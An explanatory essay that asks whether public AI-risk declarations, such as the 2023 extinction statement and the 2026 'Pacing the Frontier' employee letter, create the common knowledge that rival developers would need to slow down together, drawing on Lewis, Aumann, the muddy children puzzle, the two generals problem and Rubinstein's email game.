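# Do Public Expert Declarations Create the Common Knowledge Needed to Coordinate on AI Risk?

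## What the declarations say and what they are meant to do

Since 2023, researchers, executives and employees in artificial intelligence (AI) have signed a series of short public statements about the dangers of the technology. The shortest is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on 30 May 2023. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the frontier developers (the companies building the most capable AI models).

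The sentence follows a preamble more than twice as long, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out. In the preamble, the Center gave two reasons for the statement. The first was that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might open up discussion. The second was that the statement was "meant to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. So the Center wanted people to learn that experts were worried and that everybody else had learned it too. Organisers and signatories of later statements have repeated the claim, and some add that this kind of knowledge would allow rival companies and governments to act together.

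### Four declarations

Four declarations, meaning short public texts with many signatories, matter most here. Their requests differ a good deal.

The earliest declaration, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is also the most demanding. It is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the news a week later. The institute is a non-profit whose founders, according to Fortune (2023), include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. The letter's signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Anyone could sign, and the letter now has 31,810 signatures, including those of professors,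 company heads and members of the public. A few of the early names were malicious fakes. The Center for AI Safety took more care with its statement two months later, verifying signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The pause letter does not mention common knowledge, but *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives a closely related reason for the letter. The institute believed that the labs "themselves would like a pause" and kept training larger models partly because they felt competitive pressure. On this account, a public commitment by all the labs would relieve that pressure, and the letter only requested such a commitment.

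On 22 October 2025 the same institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The term refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories asked for a prohibition on developing it, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. They were an unusually varied group. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders among more than 50,000 early signatories. The preamble follows the 2023 formula almost word for word, but the institute now wanted common knowledge of the growing number of people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence", a much stronger position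 than taking a risk seriously.

The most recent of the four, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a statement by employees of frontier developers, published on 28 July 2026. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company also helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A copy of the list saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Just under a quarter signed anonymously.

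The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development across companies without stopping it. They asked for the means to slow down later, arguing that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down now.

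John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, signed both the 2023 sentence and the 2026 statement. He explained his second signature in a comment on the site, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, went further in his comment, writing that "coordination becomes possible" once people in China, in the US and at the various labs see that all the others also think a slowdown is needed.

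Klingner's version would matter most if it came true, but it goes further than the text he signed. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, signed the same text while warning that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, so the two signatures don't show that both men want to slow down. The statement separates preparation from action so that people could sign it whatever they thought of a slowdown today, and the blogger thezvi praised it for this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In remarks reproduced in the same post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" covers both today's security failures and the replacement of humanity, and that different readers will interpret it differently.

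### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

An engineer who thinks the race to build more powerful AI is dangerous holds a first-order belief, a belief about the world. She also holds higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. She may think that her counterparts at a rival company are as worried as she is, or that they are not worried at all, and she may have a view about what they think she believes. Higher-order beliefs can easily be wrong. Everyone at both companies could be worried while each person thinks the others are calm.

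A declaration can change either kind of belief. A politician who had never thought about extinction may begin to worry because Hinton does, which changes a first-order belief. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* already knew their own opinions, but they could learn from it how many colleagues and competitors would sign the same words, and that those people were now learning the same about them. The claim about common knowledge concerns this second effect.

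A small example shows why the second effect might matter. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race without seeing the other's decision. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show how good each outcome is for a developer after weighing profit, safety and everything else it cares about. The first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
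|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A does best by slowing too, which gets it 4 instead of 3. If B races, A does best by racing, which gets it 2 instead of 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate only if the other will. Both slowing and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither player gains by switching alone. Two developers can therefore keep racing indefinitely and get 2 each, even though both would prefer the 4 they would get if both slowed.

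How sure of B does A have to be? Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will slow. Slowing brings A 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Racing brings 3 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p. The averages are:

- slowing: 4p
- racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Slowing is the better choice when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. This value of 2/3 is the confidence threshold, the probability of the other player cooperating above which cooperating is a player's best choice. A developer that thinks B has a 60% chance of slowing expects 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it would like a joint slowdown and thinks B is more likely than not to slow. At 70%, it expects 2.8 from slowing and 2.7 from racing, so it slows.

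B is making the same calculation about A, so each developer's choice depends on higher-order beliefs. Even if A knows for certain that B has exactly the payoffs in the table, A cannot conclude that B will slow, because B will slow only if it is at least two-thirds sure that A will. A therefore has to judge B's confidence in A, which depends in turn on what B thinks about A's confidence in B. Telling each developer privately that the other is worried would settle only the first step in this reasoning. A message that both receive, and that both know the other has received, might settle more.

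In another version of the game, the developer that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a clear lead is worth a great deal of money or power. The other numbers stay the same.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing now brings 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is greater than the 4p from slowing for every probability from 0 to 1. Even if A were certain that B would slow, A would get 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. There is no longer a level of confidence in B at which A would choose to slow, so better information about B's intentions changes only the payoff A expects from racing.

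The change from one game to the other is gradual. If t is the lone racer's payoff and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold is 2/(6 − t). It is 2/3 when t is 3, 0.8 when t is 3.5, and 1 when t is 4. Beyond that, no degree of confidence is enough. So a declaration could in principle help by raising p, or by persuading a developer that a lone win would be dangerous for the winner too, which would lower t. Only raising p involves common knowledge.

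Public discussion tends to blur the two games. Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" in which everyone may be safer slowing together, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables, since a lab that slows alone gets 0 in each. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) similarly defines a situation in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes that defecting is in its interest. This definition leaves open whether a developer would still want to defect if it were sure the others would cooperate. The two games differ on that question, and people close to the declarations seem to answer it differently. The Future of Life Institute maintained in its FAQs that nobody "wins" by launching uncontrollable systems, which points to the first table. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote in his comment on *Pacing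 the Frontier* that it is by default in the interest of individual companies and countries to accelerate as hard as they can, whatever is best for humanity, which sounds more like the second.

### The argument in four premises

For a declaration to bring about a coordinated slowdown by creating common knowledge, four things have to be true.

1. Publicity: the declaration is public enough. The people whose decisions count have seen it, and they know that the others have seen it.
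2. Content: a signature reveals both concern about the risk and willingness to act on it, which in the example means slowing if the other developer does.
3. Need: doubt about the others is what blocks action. The developers are in the first table, with p too low.
4. Sufficiency: removing the doubt is enough for action that lasts.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. Even if the declaration is fully public, p may barely change if people sign it for many different reasons. In addition, the players in the table are companies, but most signatories are individuals who cannot commit a company. And if the real payoffs resemble the second table, the developers will race even if the first two premises hold.

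The threshold makes it hard to judge a declaration by its results. In the example, a declaration that raised each developer's confidence from 40% to 60% would change nobody's behaviour, while a smaller rise from 60% to 70% would change everyone's. If companies go on racing after a declaration, it may still have changed what they believe about each other.

The premise that common knowledge is sufficient for coordination is the strongest of the four, and the texts give it little support. The pause letter's organisers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, with governments ready to step in. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for pacing and asked for those tools, which suggests they did not think mutual awareness was enough. Schulman wants the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the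 government gets involved. Even Klingner wrote only that coordination becomes possible. It is fairer to attribute to them the weaker claim that common knowledge is necessary for coordination, which still depends on the first three premises.

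## Common knowledge and how a public announcement produces it

Everyone in a group can know something without knowing that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student has heard separately that the instructor will be late. The students have shared knowledge, but each may think that she alone has heard. Then one of them says so aloud. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the lateness is now common knowledge.

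One short remark can give the members of a class infinitely many new facts about one another. Most later explanations of this go back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* or to the mathematician Robert Aumann's work in 1976.

### Lewis's definition

Lewis looked for a finite description of a situation from which the endless series would follow. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, reconstructs his argument. It depends on the word "indicates". An event indicates a fact to you if having reason to believe that the event happened would thereby give you reason to believe the fact. For Lewis, a fact is common knowledge in a group when there is some state of affairs that meets three conditions:

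1. Everyone has reason to believe that the state of affairs holds.
2. The state of affairs indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that it holds.
3. The state of affairs indicates the fact to everyone.

Suppose someone reads out a list of signatories at a meeting, with Ann and Bob both in the room. The reading is the state of affairs, and the fact is that Geoffrey Hinton has signed. Ann hears the reading, so she has reason to believe that Hinton signed. She can also see that Bob hears it. If she assumes that Bob draws the same conclusion from it, she has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe that Hinton signed. Bob can reason the same way about Ann. Ann can see that too, so she has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe that she has reason to believe it. Every further level follows in the same way, without anything more having to happen in the room.

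The series consists of reasons to believe, and Ann may never form most of the beliefs they support. She has good reason to accept the ninth level even if she stops thinking after the second. Lewis's account therefore avoids the objection that no one can hold infinitely many thoughts.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that Bob takes the same thing from the reading as Ann. Lewis required people to have reason to believe that they share background information and standards of inference, at least nearly enough. Vromen points out that Lewis never derived this step from his definitions, so it has to stand as an axiom. The assumption is also hard to satisfy for a declaration on AI. Nate Soares objected that readers of *Pacing the Frontier* would interpret the phrase "address emerging risks" differently. If he is right, readers can have common knowledge that a thousand people signed those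 words without having common knowledge of any particular reading of them.

### Aumann's definition and the fixed point

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives a precise definition of common knowledge for a theorem about people whose opinions differ. The definition starts with a set of possible worlds, each a full description of how things might be. A person's information partition divides these worlds into cells. She can tell which cell contains the actual world, but not which world in that cell is the actual one. She knows a fact if it is true in every world in that cell.

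The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write E(F) for "everyone in the group knows F". Applying the operator twice gives E²(F), "everyone knows that everyone knows F", and E³(F) adds one more layer. Common knowledge of F, written C(F), is the whole unending series:

C(F) = E(F) and E²(F) and E³(F) and so on

Aumann's method avoids the impossible task of checking such a series line by line. We start at the actual world and move to any world that someone in the group cannot tell apart from it, then to any world that someone, perhaps a different person, cannot tell apart from that one, and so on. F is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every world reachable this way. If F is false in a world reached after k steps, then E^k(F) fails.

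A definition that the logician Jon Barwise made precise, building on an idea of the philosopher Gilbert Harman, is circular on purpose. It describes common knowledge of F as a situation X that satisfies the equation

X = E(F and X)

In words, X is the situation in which everyone knows F and also knows that they are in X. The whole series follows from this. Everyone knows that X holds, and X includes everyone's knowing F, so everyone knows that everyone knows F. Repeating this step gives the third level and all the others. Because X appears in its own definition, mathematicians call it a fixed point. The equation has other solutions, including one that is never true, so the definition picks the solution that all the others imply. Halpern and Moses think this definition is closer to how common knowledge arises in practice. People who hear an announcement together enter a single state that includes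 knowing they are in it, rather than learning infinitely many things one after another.

The endless series and the fixed point are equivalent when knowledge is modeled with Aumann's partitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Barwise argued in *Three views of common knowledge* that they are not equivalent in general and that the fixed point is the better analysis. The disagreement doesn't affect an example with a few dozen worlds.

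### Three researchers who talk only in pairs

Researchers A, B and C work at three rival companies, and all three are worried about the race to build more powerful AI. Each has talked privately with each of the others, sharing only their own opinions. None of them knows whether the other two have ever talked to each other. Call the fact that all three are worried W.

Each of the three researchers could be worried or calm, and each of the three conversations could have taken place or not. That gives eight combinations of attitudes and eight of conversations, so there are 64 possible worlds. Three of these worlds are enough to find where knowledge fails.

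| World | A | B | C | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | worried | worried | worried | A–B, A–C, B–C |
| 2 | worried | worried | worried | A–B, A–C |
| 3 | worried | worried | calm | A–B, A–C |

A has spoken to both B and C, but she does not know whether they have spoken to each other, so she cannot tell world 1 from world 2. W is true in both worlds, so A knows W. B and C know W by the same reasoning, so E(W) holds, meaning that all three know that all three are worried.

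The second-order condition, E²(W), fails. In world 2, B has never spoken to C, so B cannot rule out world 3, in which C is calm. A cannot rule out world 2, so she does not know that B knows that C is worried.

The three could keep meeting in pairs and start telling each other whom they have spoken to. Everyone would then know that everyone knows W, and they might gain a few higher orders of knowledge, but W would never become common knowledge. Suppose the last meeting is between A and B. C cannot tell whether it took place, so if W were common knowledge after the meeting, it would have to be common knowledge without it too. The same argument applies to each earlier meeting, so W would have to have been common knowledge before anyone had spoken, which it was not.

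Now suppose that A, B and C together read a short statement of concern with all three of their names under it. Assume for the moment that only worried people sign. All three can then immediately rule out every world in which any of them is calm, including world 3. A still can't rule out world 2, because A doesn't know whether B and C ever met. But even in world 2, B has now read C's name and so knows that C is worried. No number of steps from world to world leads to one with a calm researcher, so W is common knowledge.

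A lack of second-order knowledge can be enough to keep a developer from slowing down. Take the two developers from the first table, who each get 4 if both slow down. Suppose A has learned privately that B is worried, and thinks there is a 60% chance that B has learned that A is worried. Suppose also that B would race if it had not learned this. Then A can put the chance of B slowing down at no more than 60%, which is below the two-thirds it needs, so A races even if B does know that A is worried. A public statement by both developers would remove this 60% limit. It would not by itself raise A's confidence above two-thirds, because both racing remains a stable outcome even when each developer's worry is common knowledge.

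### Announcing what everybody already knows

A, B and C learned nothing from the list about one another's opinions that they had not already heard in private. The muddy children puzzle shows that such an announcement can still change what people do. In *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, van Ditmarsch (2026) traces the puzzle to a face-smearing game described in an 1823 footnote to Rabelais.

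Some children in a group have mud on their faces. Each child can see the others' faces but not her own, and all of them reason perfectly. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks any child who knows whether she is muddy to step forward.

Suppose Anne and Bill are muddy and Cath is clean. Nobody steps forward at the first request, because Anne can see mud on Bill and Bill can see mud on Anne. Anne can then reason that if her own face were clean, Bill would have seen no mud on the others, and he would have known from the father's words that he was the muddy one. He would have stepped forward. He didn't, so Anne must be muddy. Bill reasons the same way about Anne, and both step forward at the second request. With m muddy children, all m step forward at the mth request.

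Halpern and Moses prove that without the father's announcement, nobody ever steps forward, even though both muddy children could see from the beginning that someone was muddy. Anne would learn nothing from Bill's staying put, since he would have done so even if he had seen only clean faces. After the announcement, he would step forward if he saw only clean faces, so his staying put is evidence that he sees a muddy one.

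The puzzle also shows that second-order knowledge is not always enough. With three muddy children, each sees two muddy faces, so everyone knows that someone is muddy, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. The muddy children still can't work out that they are muddy, because they lack the third order, E³. In general, m muddy children have the first m − 1 orders of knowledge before their father speaks, and they need the mth.

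The puzzle's result depends heavily on the children being perfect logicians and trusting each other to be. Van Ditmarsch describes what happens if Anne is the only muddy child and mistakenly stays where she is at the first request. Bill and Cath then each wrongly conclude that they must be muddy. So the puzzle proves that announcing a known fact can change behaviour, but it is not evidence that chief executives reason this way.

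### Publicity and reach

The political scientist Michael Chwe took the idea of common knowledge from logic and applied it to ordinary public life in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He argues that ceremonies, rallies and big televised events help people act together because everyone in the audience can tell that everyone else is watching.

One of Chwe's examples comes from the 1996 Republican primary in the United States. A firm working for the candidate Bob Dole telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters and attacked a rival's tax plan. Dole's campaign defended the calls by arguing that they repeated the message of its television commercials. Chwe saw the two as very different, because a voter who answered the telephone had little idea whether anyone else had received such a call, whereas a voter who saw the commercial knew that other people were seeing it too. This would be true even if fewer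 people had watched the commercial than had answered the telephone, since publicity depends on what recipients can tell about one another rather than on how many of them there are.

Governments sometimes deliberately keep what people know individually from becoming common knowledge. After an attempt to raise bread prices led to major riots in Egypt in 1977, the authorities gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat with cheaper corn flour. Any customer could notice that her own loaf had shrunk, but she could not be sure how many others had noticed.

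For more systematic evidence, Chwe studied American television advertising. He found that advertisers paid more per viewer on popular programmes, and that companies selling products people want more when others have them too tended to pay this premium. Apple, for instance, introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. Buyers had to worry about whether enough others would buy the machine for anyone to write software for it. Chwe's comparison accounted for audience demographics, but it shows only how advertisers valued a mass audience. It is at best indirect evidence of what viewers believed about each other.

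Chwe limits this argument to assurance games. In a prisoner's dilemma, publicity is not enough, and something such as legal or social sanctions has to change what people want.

The psychologist Steven Pinker extends the argument in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025), which begins with the boy who says that the emperor has no clothes. The boy tells the crowd only what they can already see, but because he says it where everyone can hear, their deference turns to ridicule. According to Pinker, nobody in the crowd has to work out what others think about each other's thoughts, because people simply register that something is "out there" for all to see. He thinks they do this so quickly that it is almost like having a sense organ for common knowledge. He also thinks people often try to avoid common knowledge, for example by hinting at what they could say outright.

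Pinker applies the idea to financial bubbles, revolutions, blushing and long goodbyes. An idea applied this widely is at some risk of being fitted to events after they happen. His claim that people can readily tell public information from private information is easier to check, and psychologists and economists have tested it in the lab.

### Four ways for worry to become known

Suppose a company polls its staff about AI risk and sends each employee the result in a private letter. Everyone learns that 80% of their colleagues are worried, but not who else has received a letter. The result is therefore shared knowledge but not common knowledge. Van Ditmarsch describes a similar version of the muddy children puzzle, in which the father promises to give each child the information in a private envelope. All the envelopes arrive, but no child knows whether the others have theirs yet. If only one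 child is muddy, she still steps forward, because she needs only the information itself, but if two are muddy, neither ever does, however often their father asks. The company could make the poll result common knowledge by announcing to all employees that everyone has received the same letter.

An anonymous survey with published results can make the total common knowledge, but not the names. If the published result for A, B and C is that all three are worried, anonymity makes no difference, because everyone can infer each person's answer. Now suppose that C is calm and the result is two out of three. A knows that she is one of the two, but she cannot tell whether the other is B or C. The total is still enough for someone who only wants to know how common a view is. It might also correct a serious mistake about that, such as the one in a 1972 survey that Chwe cites, where 15% of white Americans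 favoured racial segregation while 72% thought that most white people in their area did. Social psychologists call such errors about what others think pluralistic ignorance. But a developer that is deciding whether to slow down wants to know about one particular rival, which it cannot learn from a total. The anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* have the same limitation. They add to the count at each company, but colleagues cannot tell whose they are.

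In everyday English, most people use "common knowledge" to mean a rumour that everyone has heard. Pinker notes that this is almost the opposite of the technical meaning, because people know an open secret but do not acknowledge it. In one of Chwe's examples, a man named George told his friends one at a time that he was gay and asked the first two not to discuss it yet. Soon everyone knew, but each friend kept it secret until they began to talk about it among themselves. Worry about AI inside a company could easily stay an open secret for years if people who have confided in each other over lunch never mention it in a meeting. The Center for AI Safety had something like this in mind when it wrote that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

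Of the four, a signed list on the front page of a newspaper comes closest to what Lewis described. Readers see the names in a place where they expect other readers to look. They also learn from it who is worried and how many people are. But some people will skip the story, and no reader can be sure exactly who has seen it. On a strict reading of the definition, small doubts of this kind are enough to prevent common knowledge. The names also have to be genuine. The 2023 pause letter carried some fake names in its first days, so early readers had reason to doubt that the people listed had signed.

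### Knowing who signed and knowing that the danger is real

The example of A, B and C assumed that only worried people sign. Without this assumption, we must also consider worlds in which C signed for other reasons, perhaps because her friends did or because she wanted her company to look responsible. The front page rules out the worlds in which C's name is missing, but not these. It therefore becomes common knowledge that C signed, but her worry becomes common knowledge only if everyone takes a signature as proof of worry and expects everyone else to do the same.

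The signatures do not establish that the danger is real, since all three researchers could be sincere and mistaken. A reader who thinks Hinton is wrong about extinction learns the same thing from the 2023 statement as a convinced reader does, that Hinton signed it. In the strict sense, only true things can be known, so if the danger were imaginary, no number of signatures could make it common knowledge. Lewis's version is looser because it requires only reasons to believe, and people can have excellent reasons to believe something false. In a footnote that Vromen quotes, Lewis later called his own term "unfortunate" because what a group holds in this way may fall short of knowledge and may even be false.

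The Center for AI Safety wanted common knowledge of how many experts take the risk seriously. A declaration can come close to producing that without settling whether the experts are right. Common knowledge of beliefs might even be enough for the two developers, because the payoffs in the table depend on what each developer believes about the danger. Two developers that were both mistaken about it, and knew each other's beliefs, would be in the same assurance game as two that were right. But the developers themselves have to hold the belief. If a thousand of their employees sign, both boards can have common knowledge that the staff are worried while neither board knows what the other thinks.

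## How public a declaration has to be

No declaration creates common knowledge in the strict sense, because nobody can be quite sure that everyone who matters has read it. The publicity premise is therefore always false if taken literally, but the two developers may still be able to coordinate. Game theorists have found conditions under which a small doubt about who has read the letter does only a little damage to coordination, and others under which it destroys coordination.

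### Two generals and a messenger

Computer scientists ran into the problem when they tried to make separate machines act at the same moment. Halpern and Moses explain it with a story about two divisions of an army camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have not agreed on a plan and can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will.

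General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so he will not attack yet, and B knows this. B therefore sends back an acknowledgement, but cannot tell whether it arrived.

No number of messages solves the problem. If some number were enough to guarantee a joint attack, there would be a smallest such number. The general who sent the last of these messages would attack without knowing whether it arrived. Because neither general ever attacks alone, the other would have to attack even if that message were lost. Fewer messages would therefore have been enough, contradicting the choice of the smallest number. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

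Perfectly reliable messengers would not quite be enough either. Suppose a message always arrives, either at once or after one second. After a second the sender knows that the receiver has it, but each further round of "I know that you know" takes another second, so the series never ends. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, people can never gain common knowledge of any new fact. Even the father's announcement to the muddy children doesn't create it, because no child can be sure that the others understood him at exactly the same instant.

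They did not think this makes coordination hopeless, since it rules out only a guarantee of perfect simultaneity. The generals could still arrange to attack together with high probability. Halpern and Moses also define weaker states of knowledge for messages that reach everyone within a known interval, or that reach everyone eventually. A newspaper statement is roughly this kind of message, since readers in California and Beijing see it at different hours. Companies that take months to decide whether to slow down do not need to agree to the second, so timing is a minor obstacle for a declaration. Doubt about whether the news arrived at all is harder to dismiss.

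### A mast that is obviously tall enough

The philosopher Harvey Lederman thinks common knowledge may be out of reach even for two people looking at the same object. In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), he imagines two perfect reasoners, Roman and Columba, on a game show. The hosts show them a toy boat with a 100 cm mast and then replace it with another. If the new mast is taller and both players press a button, each wins $1,000. A player who presses alone, or when the new mast is not taller, pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, so both can obviously press.

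But the same object can look slightly different to different people. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, for all he knows it looks 3% shorter, or 291 cm, to Columba. If it did look 291 cm tall to her, for all she would know it looks another 3% shorter, or about 282 cm, to him. After 37 such steps the height is about 97 cm, which is less than that of the first mast. The players therefore lack thirty-eighth-order knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and so lack common knowledge of it.

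Lederman extends the argument to spoken words and eventually to everything. He admits that it relies on demanding premises, such as the players having public information about how much people's perceptions vary. The argument does not prove that people never have common knowledge, though he is inclined to believe they never do.

Lederman argues that Roman should press because he knows from experience that Columba will. People tend to do their part when it is plain to everyone which actions would be best for all of them, as when diners pass soup without spilling it. If he is right, a declaration needs to put developers in a situation like others in which people have cooperated, but it doesn't need to create an endless series of beliefs about one another's beliefs. That is less demanding in one way, but rival AI companies have much less experience of slowing down together than diners have of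 passing soup.

### The email game

The generals insist on certainty, which few companies ever have. *The Electronic Mail Game*, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989), removes this requirement. Its players choose whatever gives them the best average payoff, and a small doubt can still stop them from coordinating.

In a version with the two developers, the world is either safe or dangerous, with equal probability. If it is dangerous, the payoffs are those in the first table, so each developer gets 4 if both slow down, and the confidence threshold is 2/3. If it is safe, a developer gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing, whatever the other does. Only A finds out which world they are in. If it is dangerous, A's computer automatically emails B's, which automatically confirms receipt, then A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each message with probability e, so the exchange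 eventually stops. Each developer sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

If e is 10%, the first few possibilities are as follows.

| World | Sent by A | Sent by B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Dangerous, first message lost | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| Dangerous, second message lost | 1 | 1 | 4.5% |
| Dangerous, third message lost | 2 | 1 | 4.05% |

The argument has the same form as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, with different numbers.

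1. If A has sent nothing, it knows that the world is safe, so it races.
2. If B has received nothing, the world is ten times as likely to be safe as dangerous. Slowing would cost B 2 in the safe world and gain it at most 1 in the dangerous one, so B races.
3. If A has sent one message and seen no confirmation, either the first message went missing (5%) or B's confirmation did (4.5%). A therefore thinks there is a 52.6% chance that B has received nothing, in which case B races. Even if B would slow in the other case, A's confidence in B is at most 47.4%. This is below 2/3, so A races.
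4. If B has received one message and seen no reply to its confirmation, it compares 4.5% with 4.05% and again finds a 52.6% chance that its last message went missing. A would then be in the position described in step 3 and would race, so B races too.

Every later position works the same way. In general, the chance that a developer's last message went missing, given that no confirmation has come, is

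e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e)

which is always more than 1/2. Confidence in the other developer is therefore always less than 1/2, and a better network only brings it closer to 1/2. After a hundred messages both developers know about the danger, know that the other knows, and so on for many levels, and they still race.

Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, point out that the argument holds even if the safe state is initially very unlikely, as long as the network is reliable enough. If the safe state has only a 1% chance and the network loses only 1% of messages, B still races when it receives no message, and the rest of the argument follows.

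They also show how much the outcome depends on the players being free to decide for themselves. Suppose A and B could bind themselves in advance to a simple rule, under which A slows whenever it learns of danger and B slows whenever it receives the first message. If the network loses 10% of messages, both would slow in 90% of dangerous cases. In the dangerous world A would average 3.6 and B 3.9, far better than the 2 each gets when both race. But when A has waited for a confirmation and none has arrived, it expects about 2.5 from racing and only 1.9 from slowing, so without the binding rule it would race.

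### Why the threshold and the confirmations matter

Both developers race in the email game because their threshold is above 1/2. If a lone racer got only 1 instead of 3, the formula 2/(6 − t) would put the threshold at 40%, and a developer that was 47.4% sure the other would slow would slow too. A could slow as soon as it learned of the danger, B could slow as soon as it received the first message, and neither would gain by switching. Rubinstein's result therefore applies only when developers would race if they thought the other was equally likely to slow or race, not to every game with a small doubt.

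The automatic confirmations also make coordination harder. If A's computer sent one message and B's computer were not set up to reply, A would still be 90% sure that B had received it, and both could slow down. When A expects a confirmation and none comes, the silence is evidence that something has gone wrong. A single broadcast can therefore be better for coordination than a long exchange of assurances.

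Lederman raises a different objection in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017). He imagines generals who exchanged seventeen messages but stayed in camp, telling their queen, "Your highness, with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". He thinks that attacking would have been rational, and that the email argument wrongly assumes the generals have common belief in each other's rationality. Each step of that argument depends on what one player thinks the other will work out about the first, and a hundred messages need about a hundred such steps. If A thinks that any sensible developer would slow after receiving three messages, A should slow once it knows that B has received three. Lederman constructs a model of the generals' problem in which both are rational and both attack after finitely many messages. The email game therefore can't prove that real companies would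 fail to coordinate, though the model doesn't show that they would succeed.

### Common p-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with a degree of confidence. A group has common p-belief in a fact when everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p that everyone does so, and so on without end. Common knowledge is roughly the case where p is 1.

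As with Barwise's fixed point, we can check an endless series by finding one suitable event. Call an event F p-evident if, whenever F happens, everyone gives F a probability of at least p. Suppose that F is p-evident for A and B, and that both are sure of the danger whenever F happens. Then danger is common p-belief whenever F happens. The proof is short:

- When F happens, A and B both believe in the danger.
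- Each gives F a probability of at least p. Since both believe in the danger whenever F happens, each gives a probability of at least p to both believing in it.
- That is true whenever F happens, so each also gives a probability of at least p to its being true of both of them. Repeating this step gives every further level.

Now suppose that experts publish a letter only if the world is dangerous, and that each developer has a 90% chance of reading it, independently of the other. Let F be the event that both have read it. A developer that has read the letter is sure of the danger and 90% sure that the other has read it too. So F is 0.9-evident, and when F occurs, danger is common 0.9-belief.

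Suppose B slows if it has read the letter. A reader at A then expects 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 from slowing and 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 from racing, so A slows. B reasons the same way. A developer that has seen no letter thinks the world is probably safe and races. Slowing after reading the letter is therefore a stable outcome, or equilibrium. It holds even though each developer sees a 10% chance that the other has not read the letter, whereas the generals needed certainty.

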